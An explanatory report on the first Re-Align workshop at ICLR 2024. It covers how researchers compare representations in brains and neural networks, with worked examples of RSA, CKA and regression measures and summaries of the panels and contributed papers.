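# The first Re-Align workshop on representational alignment, ICLR 2024, Vienna

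## What the workshop was and what it asked

The First Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align) took place in Vienna on Saturday 11 May 2024, as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine learning conference. The one-day workshop brought together machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists who compare the inner workings of AI models, brains and people. The five organisers listed on its site were Ilia Sucholutsky of Princeton University, Lukas Muttenthaler of TU Berlin, Erin Grant of University College London, Katherine Hermann of Google DeepMind and Jascha Achterberg of the University of Cambridge (Re-Align, 2024).

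ICLR holds its workshops after the main conference. Its *Call for Workshops* describes them as an informal venue for work in progress and a way for people with common interests to form communities. In 2024 the workshop chairs received a record 103 proposals and accepted 20 because they had only 20 rooms (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*).

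### What a representation is

A representation is the internal state a system forms in response to an input. When a person looks at a photograph of a dog, neurons in the visual cortex fire in a certain pattern. When an image-recognition network processes the same photograph, its artificial units take on certain numerical values, called activations. Both patterns are representations of the photograph. Researchers learn little from one pattern alone, so they mostly study how the patterns for different inputs relate to each other, for example whether the pattern for the dog is closer to the pattern for a cat than to the pattern for a teapot. Representational alignment is the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

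Neuroscientists can record from single cells in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a region that handles object recognition, but in people they mostly have to rely on brain scans. If the region arranges the same set of images in the same way in both species, that is evidence for a common code and gives some justification for applying findings from monkeys to humans. If the arrangements differ, those findings are a less reliable guide to humans than they seemed.

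Cognitive scientists make such comparisons to learn, for instance, whether people from different cultures have different expectations about musical rhythm, or whether words that are close in meaning in one language are also close in another. Machine learning researchers usually ask whether a computer vision model has learned human-like representations that will generalise, or whether a small network can acquire what a large one has learned.

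### The call for papers

The organisers opened their call with the question "What makes a good representation?" and named three ways researchers try to answer it. Researchers can study downstream behaviour, meaning what a system does with its representations, inspect the representations directly, or characterise the system's inductive biases, which are its built-in preferences for one generalisation over another when both fit the data. In the organisers' view, each of these methods measures an AI system against a "ground truth" system, usually a person or a population of people. They complained that the three fields nevertheless "currently lack a shared framework for conveying insights across methodologies and disciplines".

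Re-Align then put six questions to possible contributors:

1. *How can researchers measure representational alignment between biological and artificial systems?* A brain scan and a layer of a neural network produce numbers of different kinds and in different quantities, so someone has to decide what would count as agreement between them.
2. *Can representational alignment show whether AI systems use the same strategies as humans to solve tasks?* Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. A model might label a photograph "cow" because of the grass, and a check on its answers alone could miss this.
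3. *What are the consequences of alignment, whether positive, neutral or negative?* The organisers did not take it for granted that more alignment is better.
4. *How does it connect to behavioural alignment and value alignment?* Behavioural alignment is agreement in outputs or choices, whatever goes on inside. Value alignment is the goal, familiar from AI safety, of building systems that act in accordance with human values. It is not obvious that similar representations produce either of them.
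5. *How can researchers increase or decrease the representational alignment of an AI system?* This moves from observation to intervention, for example by training a network further so that its distances between images come closer to human judgements of similarity.
6. *How does the degree of alignment between two systems affect their ability to compete, cooperate and communicate?* Here the two systems may be a person and a model, or two people, and alignment is a possible cause of how well they get on together.

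In the form it circulated to people interested in taking part, Re-Align added that the focus would generally be on aligning models with humans, but that work on other pairings, such as models with other models, was welcome. The phrase "ground truth" fits comparisons between models and humans better than the other pairings, because it treats the human as the standard against which the model is tested. There is no such standard for two neural networks, and even for a human and a model, the third question leaves open whether the human representation is always desirable.

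Re-Align's archived page no longer shows the workshop's 2024 deadlines and page limits, because Re-Align switched off the sections with the full call, the dates and the schedule. For all its workshops, ICLR suggested a submission date of 3 February 2024 and required decisions by 3 March, which gives an approximate timetable. Re-Align credits 99 reviewers. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re$^4$-Align)* (2026), by the organisers of a later edition, counts 303 papers on these topics among those submitted to ICLR 2024. That count covers the whole conference, so it measures the size of the field better than the size of the workshop.

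### The position paper

The organisers had already proposed a shared framework in a position paper, which they offered as a common reference for the discussions. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2023) was first posted in October 2023 as a working paper open to suggestions. The workshop tested the framework before an audience of outsiders, but all five organisers and four of the five invited speakers were among the paper's 29 authors.

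Sucholutsky and colleagues trace the trouble between the fields partly to vocabulary. Researchers had studied roughly the same thing under the names of latent space alignment, conceptual alignment, systems alignment and model alignment, among others, and one field often rediscovered what another already had. There was one widely used common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), but it did not cover the full range of the work and not every discipline used it equally. The authors' remedy is to describe every study by the same five components:

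- the **data**, meaning the stimuli over which the researchers compare the systems;
- the **systems** themselves, which may be people, animals or neural networks;
- the **measurements** that the researchers take of each system;
- the **embeddings**, or inferred representations, that they construct from those measurements;
- the **alignment function**, which takes the two sets of embeddings and returns a score.

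In a revision of November 2023, Sucholutsky and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of macaques and humans that the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues published in 2008. The data are the same images for both species. The systems are the macaque and the human, and the state of each is the activity of all its neurons while it views an image, though nobody can observe all of that activity.

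Researchers instead have measurements, which differ a good deal between the species. Electrodes recorded 674 single cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. The human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 316 voxels, blocks of tissue about two millimetres on a side, from the corresponding region in four people.

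No cell in the monkey corresponds to a particular voxel in the human, and a list of 674 numbers cannot be compared directly with a list of 316. The embedding step solves this by comparing images within each species. For every pair of images, the researchers calculate the difference between the two response patterns as one minus their correlation. With n images this gives n(n − 1)/2 distances, so 100 images would give 4,950. The resulting table of distances is the same size for the monkey and the human, however many cells or voxels were used.

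The alignment function then correlates the two tables. A high correlation means that pairs of images that evoke very different patterns in the monkey also tend to do so in the human. This method, called RSA, is attractive because it doesn't require a map from cells to voxels.

Each of these steps requires a choice, and the score depends on all of them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, for example, picked the voxels that had responded most strongly to visual objects in a separate set of data, and ran control analyses with the region defined in other ways. A low score might come from a real difference between the species, or from differences in what electrodes and scanners can detect. The first version of the position paper treats the measured response more or less as the representation. In the November revision, Sucholutsky and colleagues separate the internal state from its measurement, which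 makes the second possibility easier to see.

The data are stimuli s₁ to sₙ, and the two systems are functions f and g that turn each stimulus into an internal state. Measurement yields X for the first system and Y for the second, embedding turns these into V and W, and the alignment function δ gives a single number, δ(V, W). The embedding step is optional, and measurement can be trivial for an artificial network, since researchers can often read out its whole internal state. The first version of the paper presents the formalism as a starting point and acknowledges that a mathematical function may not capture the full complexity of a biological system.

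In their framework, Sucholutsky and colleagues also sort research by three aims: measuring alignment, bridging two representational spaces, and increasing alignment. Bridging means mapping the representations of two systems into a shared space, so that researchers can compare them directly or pool them. All three aims appear in all three fields, as these examples from the position paper show.

| Aim | Cognitive science | Neuroscience | Machine learning |
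|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Compare expectations about music across cultures | Compare the same brain region in monkeys and humans | Test whether a vision model has human-like representations |
| Bridging | Describe different people's representations along the same dimensions | Map several people's fMRI responses into one space to strengthen the signal | Project image and text embeddings into a joint space |
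| Increasing | Adjust a network so that it better predicts human judgements | Train a network to predict brain activity | Train a small "student" network to resemble a large "teacher" |

The aims differ in how researchers use the alignment score. A study that only measures alignment can end with the score. In bridging, researchers usually use the score as feedback to change the embedding function, without changing the systems themselves. To increase alignment, they use the feedback to change the internal representations of at least one system, or the measurements taken from it. In practice, they nearly always change the artificial system. As Sucholutsky and colleagues point out, a researcher who has recorded from a brain is unlikely to have access to its synapses.

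They warn that in this last kind of work, a good fit after training is weak evidence that the two systems were similar to begin with. Representations usually have a great many dimensions, so some nonlinear map will probably carry one system's representations onto the other's, whether or not the two have anything interesting in common. They want researchers to test the learned map on measurements not used in training. They also want researchers either to use few training examples or to limit how far the model's parameters may move, because a good score is stronger evidence when the fitting procedure has less freedom.

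The organisers aimed to expand the paper with findings from the workshop, and a revised version appeared in a journal in October 2025.

### The programme

ICLR's *First Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align)* page lists session times without a time zone. For a later edition of the workshop, the conference lists AlKhamissi, Grant and Dong's *Opening remarks* (2026) in US Pacific time, which is nine hours behind Vienna in May. If the 2024 times are also in Pacific time, the organisers opened the day at 8:45 Vienna time, a morning panel on how to measure alignment began at 10:50, Bradley Love of University College London spoke at 13:50, an afternoon panel of six followed at 16:10, and the closing remarks came at 16:50. These converted times fit ICLR's *Lunch (sponsored for authors)* (2024) page, which puts check-in at 8:00 and the walk to lunch at 11:30 or whenever the morning session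 ended.

Besides Love, the invited speakers were SueYeon Chung of New York University, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind, Simon Kornblith of Anthropic and Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Chung's talk, *Spectral theory of neural prediction and alignment*, was about the mathematics of predicting neural responses.

The talk closest to the call's first two questions was *Confronting the challenges of comparing human and machine cognition*, probably Kornblith's, given Kornblith's earlier work on comparing networks. The speaker argued for looking inside AI systems because their outputs can mislead. A model may have memorised the right answer from its training data, and this is less likely to mislead comparisons of representations. But it is somewhat unclear what it means for two such complicated objects to be similar, and different definitions can lead to different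 conclusions. The speaker proposed developing many techniques and putting most trust in the conclusions they converge on.

*Aligning to learn*, which was probably Love's talk, treated alignment as something learners do as well as something researchers measure. A child learning the names of objects has to align a system of words with a system of images. According to the abstract, the natural environment contains enough information to do this without supervision, and adults align systems spontaneously even when it does not help them. On this account, people learn by aligning systems as well as from individual events.

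Toneva almost certainly spoke on *Language modeling beyond language modeling*, since its abstract opens with the same words as the abstract of an earlier lecture, *Why do large language models align with human brains* (Toneva, 2023). Language models trained only to predict the next word can also predict, to a significant degree, the brain recordings of people who are following language. To find out why, Toneva and colleagues change something specific in the model and measure how its alignment with the brain changes. They found that next-word prediction and the meanings of single words do not explain all of the alignment, and that training a model to summarise stories, or to process sound and vision, improves it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone because the researchers control what changes, but it identifies causes only on the model's side of the comparison.

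The rest of the time went to contributed talks, two poster sessions and a discussion over coffee. ICLR's schedule lists 36 contributed papers by author, without separating talks from posters. Authors who could not get a visa or afford the journey, or whose posters did not fit in the room, could take part remotely with a three-minute video, according to Re-Align's *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024) page. The sponsor, the professional services firm EY, paid for an offsite lunch for authors and speakers, according to ICLR's *Registration for lunch & poster setup* page. The organisers later announced that recordings of all the sessions were on the ICLR site, and these are the main surviving record of the panel discussions.

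## How to measure alignment: the morning panel and the papers on measures

Re-Align's morning panel discussed how to measure representational alignment, the first question in the workshop's call, and at least five contributed papers also addressed it. The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears similar to a brain. Much of the argument concerned three common measures: RSA, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the regression score.

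### Three measures, step by step

Suppose researchers present n stimuli to two systems. They record p neurons or units in one and q in the other, and write the responses as two matrices, X and Y. Each row holds the responses to one stimulus, and each column holds the responses of one neuron or unit. For CKA and regression, they first subtract each column's mean so that only differences between stimuli count.

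RSA correlates the two systems' tables of distances between stimuli. With squared distances, the entry for stimuli i and j in the first table is

dX(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between rows i and j of X. With dY defined in the same way for Y, the score is

RSA(X, Y) = corr(dX, dY), over all pairs with i < j.

It runs from −1 to 1. Researchers can also choose other distances and other kinds of correlation.

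Linear CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses inner products between stimuli instead of distances. The researchers compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. An entry of K is large when two stimuli push the same neurons in the same direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

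In this form it runs from 0 to 1.

For the regression score, researchers look for the matrix of weights B that best predicts one system from the other. They choose B to minimise

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and then compute

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖².

A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The method is ordinary linear regression when λ = 0 and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, when λ is positive. Researchers usually fit B on some stimuli and score it on others. Unlike RSA and CKA, regression can give a different score when X and Y are swapped, because X may predict Y well even when Y predicts X badly.

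### What each measure counts as a difference

In a post-workshop revision of their position paper, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same two signals. One encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and the other does the reverse. Regression would score the two systems as identical, and RSA would score them as very dissimilar. The paper gives no scores for this example, so the numbers below are this report's own illustration.

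Let each system have 100 neurons that all copy its signal, and let A and B each be 0 or 1. This gives four stimuli and six pairs of stimuli.

| Pair of stimuli (A, B) | Differs in | Squared distance, system 1 | Squared distance, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | B | 1 | 99 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | A | 99 | 1 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | both | 100 | 100 |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | both | 100 | 100 |
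| (0,1) and (1,1) | A | 99 | 1 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | B | 1 | 99 |

Both columns of distances have a mean of 66.7. The products of the paired deviations from that mean sum to −6,270.7, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 12,937.3. The RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the columns, −6,270.7 / 12,937.3 ≈ −0.48.

For CKA, let a and b be the two signals with their means subtracted. Each is a vector of four values of ±½, so it has length 1, and the two are at right angles. Then K = 99aaᵀ + bbᵀ and L = aaᵀ + 99bbᵀ. The numerator is 99 × 1 + 1 × 99 = 198, the denominator is 99² + 1² = 9,802, and the score is about 0.02.

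Regression with λ = 0 predicts perfectly in both directions. It can predict the 99 B neurons of system 2 just by copying the single B neuron of system 1 99 times.

The regression score therefore depends only on information that a linear map cannot recover, not on how many neurons carry a signal or how strongly. RSA and CKA do depend on these things, because a signal carried by 99 neurons dominates the distances and inner products. Rotating the whole pattern of activity or relabeling the neurons changes neither measure.

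The scores also depend on the details of each measure. If RSA uses Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's, the same table gives +0.5, because the step from 99 to 100 then counts as much as the step from 1 to 99. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the weight on the lone B neuron halves, and R² for the 99 neurons it predicts falls to 0.75.

CKA has a similar problem. It depends on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that can be estimated in several ways, and the formula above uses a biased estimator. Sucholutsky and colleagues also give an unbiased one, which leaves out the diagonals of K and L. On the example it yields −0.48, the same as RSA with Pearson correlation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that biased CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data at certain ratios of samples to features.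 Shuffling real neural data so that responses no longer matched their stimuli also hardly changed the biased score. A published CKA value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the estimator.

### The morning panel

Bradley Love moderated the panel, with Simon Kornblith, Sarah Harvey and Jenelle Feather as panellists. The topic was the "what, why and how of measuring representational alignment", according to ICLR's *Morning Panel* (2024) page. The recording has no transcript, so the positions below come from the panellists' papers, and they may have argued differently on the day.

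Kornblith's 2019 work on CKA bases the choice of measure on which changes to a representation should leave the score unchanged. CKA stays the same under rotation and uniform rescaling but not when some directions are stretched more than others, so it separates the two systems in the example by design.

In 2023, Harvey and colleagues showed that normalized Bures similarity (NBS) and the Procrustes distance are two forms of the same measure. The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one set of responses is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible, and the cosine of its angular form is the NBS. Some apparent disagreements between measures are therefore only differences of scale.

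Feather's position comes from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), published nine months after the panel. The paper focuses more on what score would count as success than on which measure to use. It proposes the difference between one brain and another as the standard. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of animals, then the distance from the model to each animal, and test statistically whether the two sets differ. A model passes if the test finds no difference, its distances are not systematically larger, and it also matches behaviour.

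By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some benchmarks. For macaque inferotemporal cortex, they already reach about 90% of the consistency between animals, while for primate dorsomedial frontal cortex they fall far short. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest measure that suits the question but leave the choice to the user, so the test does not settle the dispute over measures. The test is also easier to pass with few animals, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference.

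### Do the measures agree?

In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested whether alignment metrics agree, using data from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that scores vision models against primate brain recordings and behaviour. For the 80 models with scores on all 69 metrics, they correlated the model rankings for each pair of metrics. The average correlation was only 0.198. Neural and behavioural scores were weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated.

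They also looked at two metrics from outside Brain-Score. The first measures how well a model predicts which of three images people pick as the odd one out. Although this is a behavioural test, it correlated better with scores for V1, an early visual area, than with the other behavioural metrics. The second compares a model's attention maps with people's, and did not correlate significantly with any other metric.

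Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores to get its overall score. Behavioural scores vary more between models, so they largely determine the result. They explain 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while neural scores explain 33.33%. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. Putting the scores on a common scale before averaging gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original, but behaviour still dominated because of outliers among the neural scores. Averaging each model's ranks instead gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.47 with the original. They suggest that the changes are not dramatic, but 0.47 seems too low to support that description.

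They interpret this to mean that alignment has several dimensions and that each metric captures a different one. They acknowledge that this assumes the metrics are sound, since a faulty metric would also correlate poorly with the rest. The disagreement is also not purely between formulas, because a "metric" here is any procedure that gives a model a score. Two metrics may use the same mathematics but different brain areas or images.

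Sucholutsky and colleagues sensibly recommend using several measures and checking whether a conclusion holds across them. With correlations this low, many conclusions won't hold, and researchers then need another way to decide which measure to trust. One way is to check the measures against something already known. *ReSi* (2024) is a benchmark with six tests of similarity measures, each with a different ground truth. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses behaviour as the check, comparing nine similarity measures with ten behavioural metrics across 19 vision models. Some widely used measures did not track behaviour well.

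### What a high score guarantees

Cloos, Siegel and colleagues presented a more direct test at the workshop in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, using neural activity from two experiments. A year later, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2025) published a longer version at the main ICLR conference, with recordings from five monkey experiments. The results here are from that version.

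They start with a matrix of random numbers the same size as a neural recording. An optimiser then changes the numbers step by step to raise the similarity score until it is close to 1. During the optimisation, they train a decoder to read task variables from the synthetic data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots. If a high score implied that the synthetic data encoded the task as the brain does, the decoder should eventually do as well on the synthetic data as on the real recording.

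A high similarity score often did not mean that most of the task information had been captured. On recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps to control eye movements, CKA and unregularised regression came close to 1 while decoder accuracy still lagged. Ridge regression with cross-validation could fail in the same way, depending on the penalty. There was also no common threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to capture most of the task information in one dataset, but another required more than 0.8.

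Cloos and colleagues trace much of this to the principal components of the data, the directions of activity ordered by how much variance they carry. Suppose the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and someone replaces component k with noise of the same variance. The scores against the original data are then approximately

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² and NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

If a representation has two components, with variances 9 and 1, losing the smaller one leaves CKA at 81/82, or 0.99, and NBS at 0.90. The angular Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), drops to 0.71. If the task variable is in the smaller component, a researcher who looks only at CKA will hardly notice the loss.

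One counterexample is enough to show that a high score alone does not guarantee a good model of the brain. However, nobody builds brain models by pushing noise towards a high CKA, and a network trained on a task may score well because it does resemble the brain. Cloos and colleagues also concede that their results mix the behaviour of the measure with that of the optimiser. On the frontal eye field data, they found that a high angular Procrustes score forced CKA and unregularised regression scores to be high as well, but the converse did not hold. That is a reason to prefer Procrustes when low-variance signals matter.

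Marin Dujmović and colleagues made the case against RSA in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (a DNN is a deep neural network). They argued that two systems can have matching distances without having matching mechanisms. For example, one system might respond only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If objects that are alike in shininess also happen to be alike in shape, the two tables of distances will match. They call such a coincidence a second-order confound.

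In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), the longer paper behind the workshop version, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues added a small patch to each of a set of images that other researchers had shown to macaques. The patch's position indicated the image's category, and they chose the positions so that the distances between patches followed the distances between the monkeys' neural responses. A network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the patch, and its accuracy without it was around chance. Yet on the patched images, its RSA score with macaque inferotemporal cortex equalled that of a normally trained network. When the patches were placed elsewhere, the score dropped significantly.

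Dujmović and colleagues say that natural categories can produce the same effect in ordinary photographs, which have no patches arranged to match a monkey's brain. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three, so systems that use different features may arrive at similar distances. They argue that this makes misleading scores plausible in standard datasets, and they want researchers to manipulate images to break up the confounds. Their own experiment supports this remedy, since the deceptive network's RSA score was low on images without the patch.

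Two of them, Malhotra and Bowers, extended the criticism to regression in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (2024), which tested in a controlled experiment which visual features drive Brain-Score's predictions of inferotemporal activity. Feather and colleagues object to the claim that backgrounds drive these predictions disproportionately. They reply that the inferotemporal cortex itself encodes more than object category, so a good model of it should encode background information too. This is a fair answer about backgrounds, but it doesn't address the patch experiment, in which the network had learned to ignore the object altogether.

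RSA scores in these studies also changed a great deal with the choice of images. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues compared neural networks with each other on images unlike the training data and on narrow subsets such as a single class. The similarity scores changed, but statements of the form "A is more like B than C is" mostly held for what they call reasonable datasets. These presumably exclude images built to contain a confound. The result supports rankings of networks on ordinary data more than it supports inferences about mechanism.

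Flexible measures can also fail to identify the model that generated the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by simulating odd-one-out choices from known models. Even with millions of simulated choices, the evaluation identified the right model less than 80% of the time.

### Other animals as the standard

In *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, Imran Thobani and colleagues propose a way to choose the measure. They suggest mapping a model to a brain with the same kind of function needed to map one animal's brain to another's. Under this approach, the measure should ignore the difference in the 99-to-1 example only if two healthy mice can differ in that way, which is an empirical question.

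The follow-up by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. Strictness matters because a very flexible function could also map one brain area onto a different one. They therefore score each candidate on how close the same area is across subjects compared with other areas:

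s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b the average dissimilarity to other areas. A value near 1 means that the method separates the areas well.

They developed a candidate transform on simulated subjects, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting points. A linear map between two copies did only moderately well on the units' outputs but very well on the inputs to their activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's input into its output. So their transform undoes the activation function, applies a linear map, and then reapplies the activation function.

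In recordings from 31 mice shown 118 stimuli, an approximate version predicted one animal's responses from the others' better than ridge regression did. Both beat soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual neurons. On human fMRI data, ridge regression predicted best, perhaps because the scanner's resolution is too low to show the effect of the activation function.

These results suggest that a measure can both predict well and discriminate well, which had long been in doubt. Critics of regression had argued that its flexibility makes unlike systems look alike, and that stricter matching would tell them apart. Thobani and colleagues found that soft matching was worse at both prediction and discrimination, because it fails to match the same area across two animals. However, in the workshop version, soft matching did better for some comparisons between models, and the simulated subjects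 may not vary as real animals do.

Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions between models and human brain responses. Topographic networks, whose training includes a spatial constraint, predicted brain responses about as well as networks without the constraint, but brain responses predicted the topographic networks much better than the others. A model with features that the brain lacks can do well in the usual direction, from model to brain, because regression can ignore those features. Poor prediction from brain to model may also mean that the recording missed the relevant neurons, which Thobani and colleagues list as a problem for later work.

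*Only Brains Align with Brains* (ICLR 2026) argues that alignment rankings distinguish poorly between models and are not robust. It proposes looking at alignment patterns, which describe how each brain region relates to all the others. A single score for one region leaves out those relationships.

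## Comparing and changing systems: the afternoon panel and the other papers

Other papers at Re-Align used alignment for practical purposes, such as pooling several people's brain scans or studying the visual cortex of a blind person. Six of the 36 contributed papers share an author with the revised position paper, so most of the work came from outside the group that wrote the framework.

### One model for several brains

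Bridging is useful in brain imaging because scanner time is expensive, and researchers who could pool data from several people would need less from each. But brains differ in shape and organisation, so a voxel in one person has no exact counterpart in another. The best-known remedy, hyperalignment, rotates each person's responses into a common space, but it normally requires everyone to look at the same images.

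Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, did without the shared images. They wanted to reconstruct the photograph a person was looking at from an fMRI scan. Earlier systems did this well, but researchers had to train a separate model for each person on dozens of hours of scans. Scotti and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours in a scanner looking at photographs. They trained one model on seven of them, then fine-tuned it on a single hour from the eighth. The model works in four steps:

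1. Ridge regression turns the person's 13,000 to 18,000 voxel values into 4,096 numbers in a space common to all the subjects. Only this step is specific to the person.
2. A shared network converts those numbers into an estimate of the photograph's embedding in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, which the researchers had retrained to accept such embeddings, draws a picture.
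4. A second pass through the standard generator makes the picture more realistic, guided by a caption that the system has also predicted from the brain activity.

Each person's regression learns from that person's own scans, so no two people need to see the same photograph.

| Test | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindEye2, all data | MindEye1, all data | Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
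| Find the image from the brain activity, among 300 | 57.4% | 98.3% | 84.1% | not applicable |
| Find the brain activity from the image, among 300 | 79.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Two-way identification of reconstructions by CLIP features (chance is 50%) | 79.2% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 82.1% |

Scotti and colleagues write that one hour of data gives results similar in quality to those of a single-subject model trained on 40 times as much. That is roughly true of Takagi and Nishimoto's method but not of MindEye1, the team's own earlier system, which does much better than the one-hour model when it has all the data. The benefit of training on other people's data also shrinks as the new person contributes more scans.

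The first two rows of the table are corrected. Earlier versions of the paper had the two labels swapped because of a transposed matrix, until Shakib Hosseinzadeh reported the mistake. The swap hardly mattered with all the data, but with only one hour of data, it made the success rate for finding the picture from the brain activity appear to be 79% instead of 57%. The correct rate is still far above the chance rate of one in 300.

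In a smaller test on one person, Scotti and colleagues replaced the linear first step with the more flexible network from MindEye1, and success at finding the right image fell from 95.1% to 70.6%. They suggest that simple maps are less likely to fit the noise in the scans.

Their results also give more reason to distrust automatic scores. The distorted pictures from step 3 scored higher than the realistic ones from step 4 on several measures, but human raters preferred the realistic ones 72% of the time. Some models trained on only 10 or 30 minutes of one person's data seem to have produced similar nonsense whatever the input, yet scored well on SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images are in structure.

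A convincing picture is partly due to the generator, since Stable Diffusion XL can produce a plausible scene from a poor embedding. Scotti and colleagues have only shown that the method works on natural scenes, and people can defeat it by moving their heads slightly or thinking about something else. The eighth person also came from the same dataset as the other seven, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a different scanner or at a different hospital.

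### The visual cortex of a blind person

Most comparisons of a brain with a model begin by showing both the same image. Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sight*, needed another kind of input because their participant was blind. The participant had a 96-channel implant in the visual area V1. When the researchers stimulated one of three chosen electrodes, the participant saw a phosphene, a visual sensation produced without light. The participant held it in memory for three to five seconds, then pictured it again when a sound played.

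After every ten trials on an electrode, the participant described and drew the phosphene, and a sighted researcher refined the drawing in discussion with them. The 90 trials produced nine distinct phosphenes. Granley and colleagues fed the drawings to 69 vision networks and compared the networks' activations with the implant's recordings, using RSA and ridge regression.

During stimulation, the networks matched the neural activity better than the raw drawings did on every signal except the gamma band, the fastest of the brain rhythms in the study. During recall, they did so only on the beta band. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the average correlation with spiking activity in the first 200 milliseconds of stimulation was 0.518. Networks that classify photographs more accurately, or that better predict activity in the visual cortex of sighted primates, also tended to match this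 neural activity better.

Oddly, a network's score across several visual areas of sighted primates predicted its match to the blind participant's V1 better than its score for sighted primates' V1 alone. Granley and colleagues ask whether electrical stimulation triggers different processing from ordinary sight, or whether V1 takes on a different role in blind people, but data from one participant can't settle the question.

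The choice of electrode is also a possible confound, because it affected both where the phosphene appeared and which neurons received the current. Any network that distinguishes the three locations should therefore show some agreement with the recordings. The comparison with the raw drawings controls for part of this, but there are only nine drawings. Granley and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and call the work a proof of concept. If the findings hold up, designers of visual prostheses could use well-aligned networks to find more natural patterns of stimulation.

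### Moving a network towards human judgement

According to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute, Lorenz Linhardt and colleagues contributed *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* to the workshop. The paper studies image generators like the one in MindEye2.

Martin Hebart and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out of three objects and collected 1.46 million choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object. In 2023, workshop co-organiser Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used these choices to change the representations of vision networks. Sucholutsky and colleagues present this work as their main example of increasing alignment in cognitive science.

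Suppose a network represents image i as a list of numbers xᵢ. The researchers look for a matrix W and a vector b that transform every representation in the same way, and define the similarity of two images as

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b).

If people pick k as the odd one out, they have in effect paired i with j. The model gives that choice the probability

p = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

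With similarities of 2, 1 and 1, the probability of the human choice is 0.58. If the transformation raises the first similarity to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability rises to 0.79. The researchers choose W and b to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps W close to a simple rescaling. A further term preserves which images are close neighbours in the network's representation.

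This takes little compute because the network doesn't change. Most of the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested had low alignment with people at first, and a linear transformation closed much of the gap. The networks may therefore already contain much of the information that people use but weight it differently. The transformed representations also did better at learning from a few examples and at spotting anomalies.

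The position paper also cites evidence against the idea that more alignment is always better. In 2023, Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found a U-shaped relationship in which models that were highly aligned or highly misaligned with people could learn from less data than models in between. Brett Roads and Bradley Love found in 2021 that better object-recognition models often agree less with human judgements of similarity.

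*Towards behavioral alignment via representation alignment* (Pogoncheff, 2024), a project for an AI alignment course, starts from an apparently opposite trend, in which models' representations predict activity in the primate brain better as the models become more capable. Both trends can be true because brain activity and similarity judgements are different measurements. Ahlert and colleagues reported at the workshop that neural and behavioural scores are only weakly correlated.

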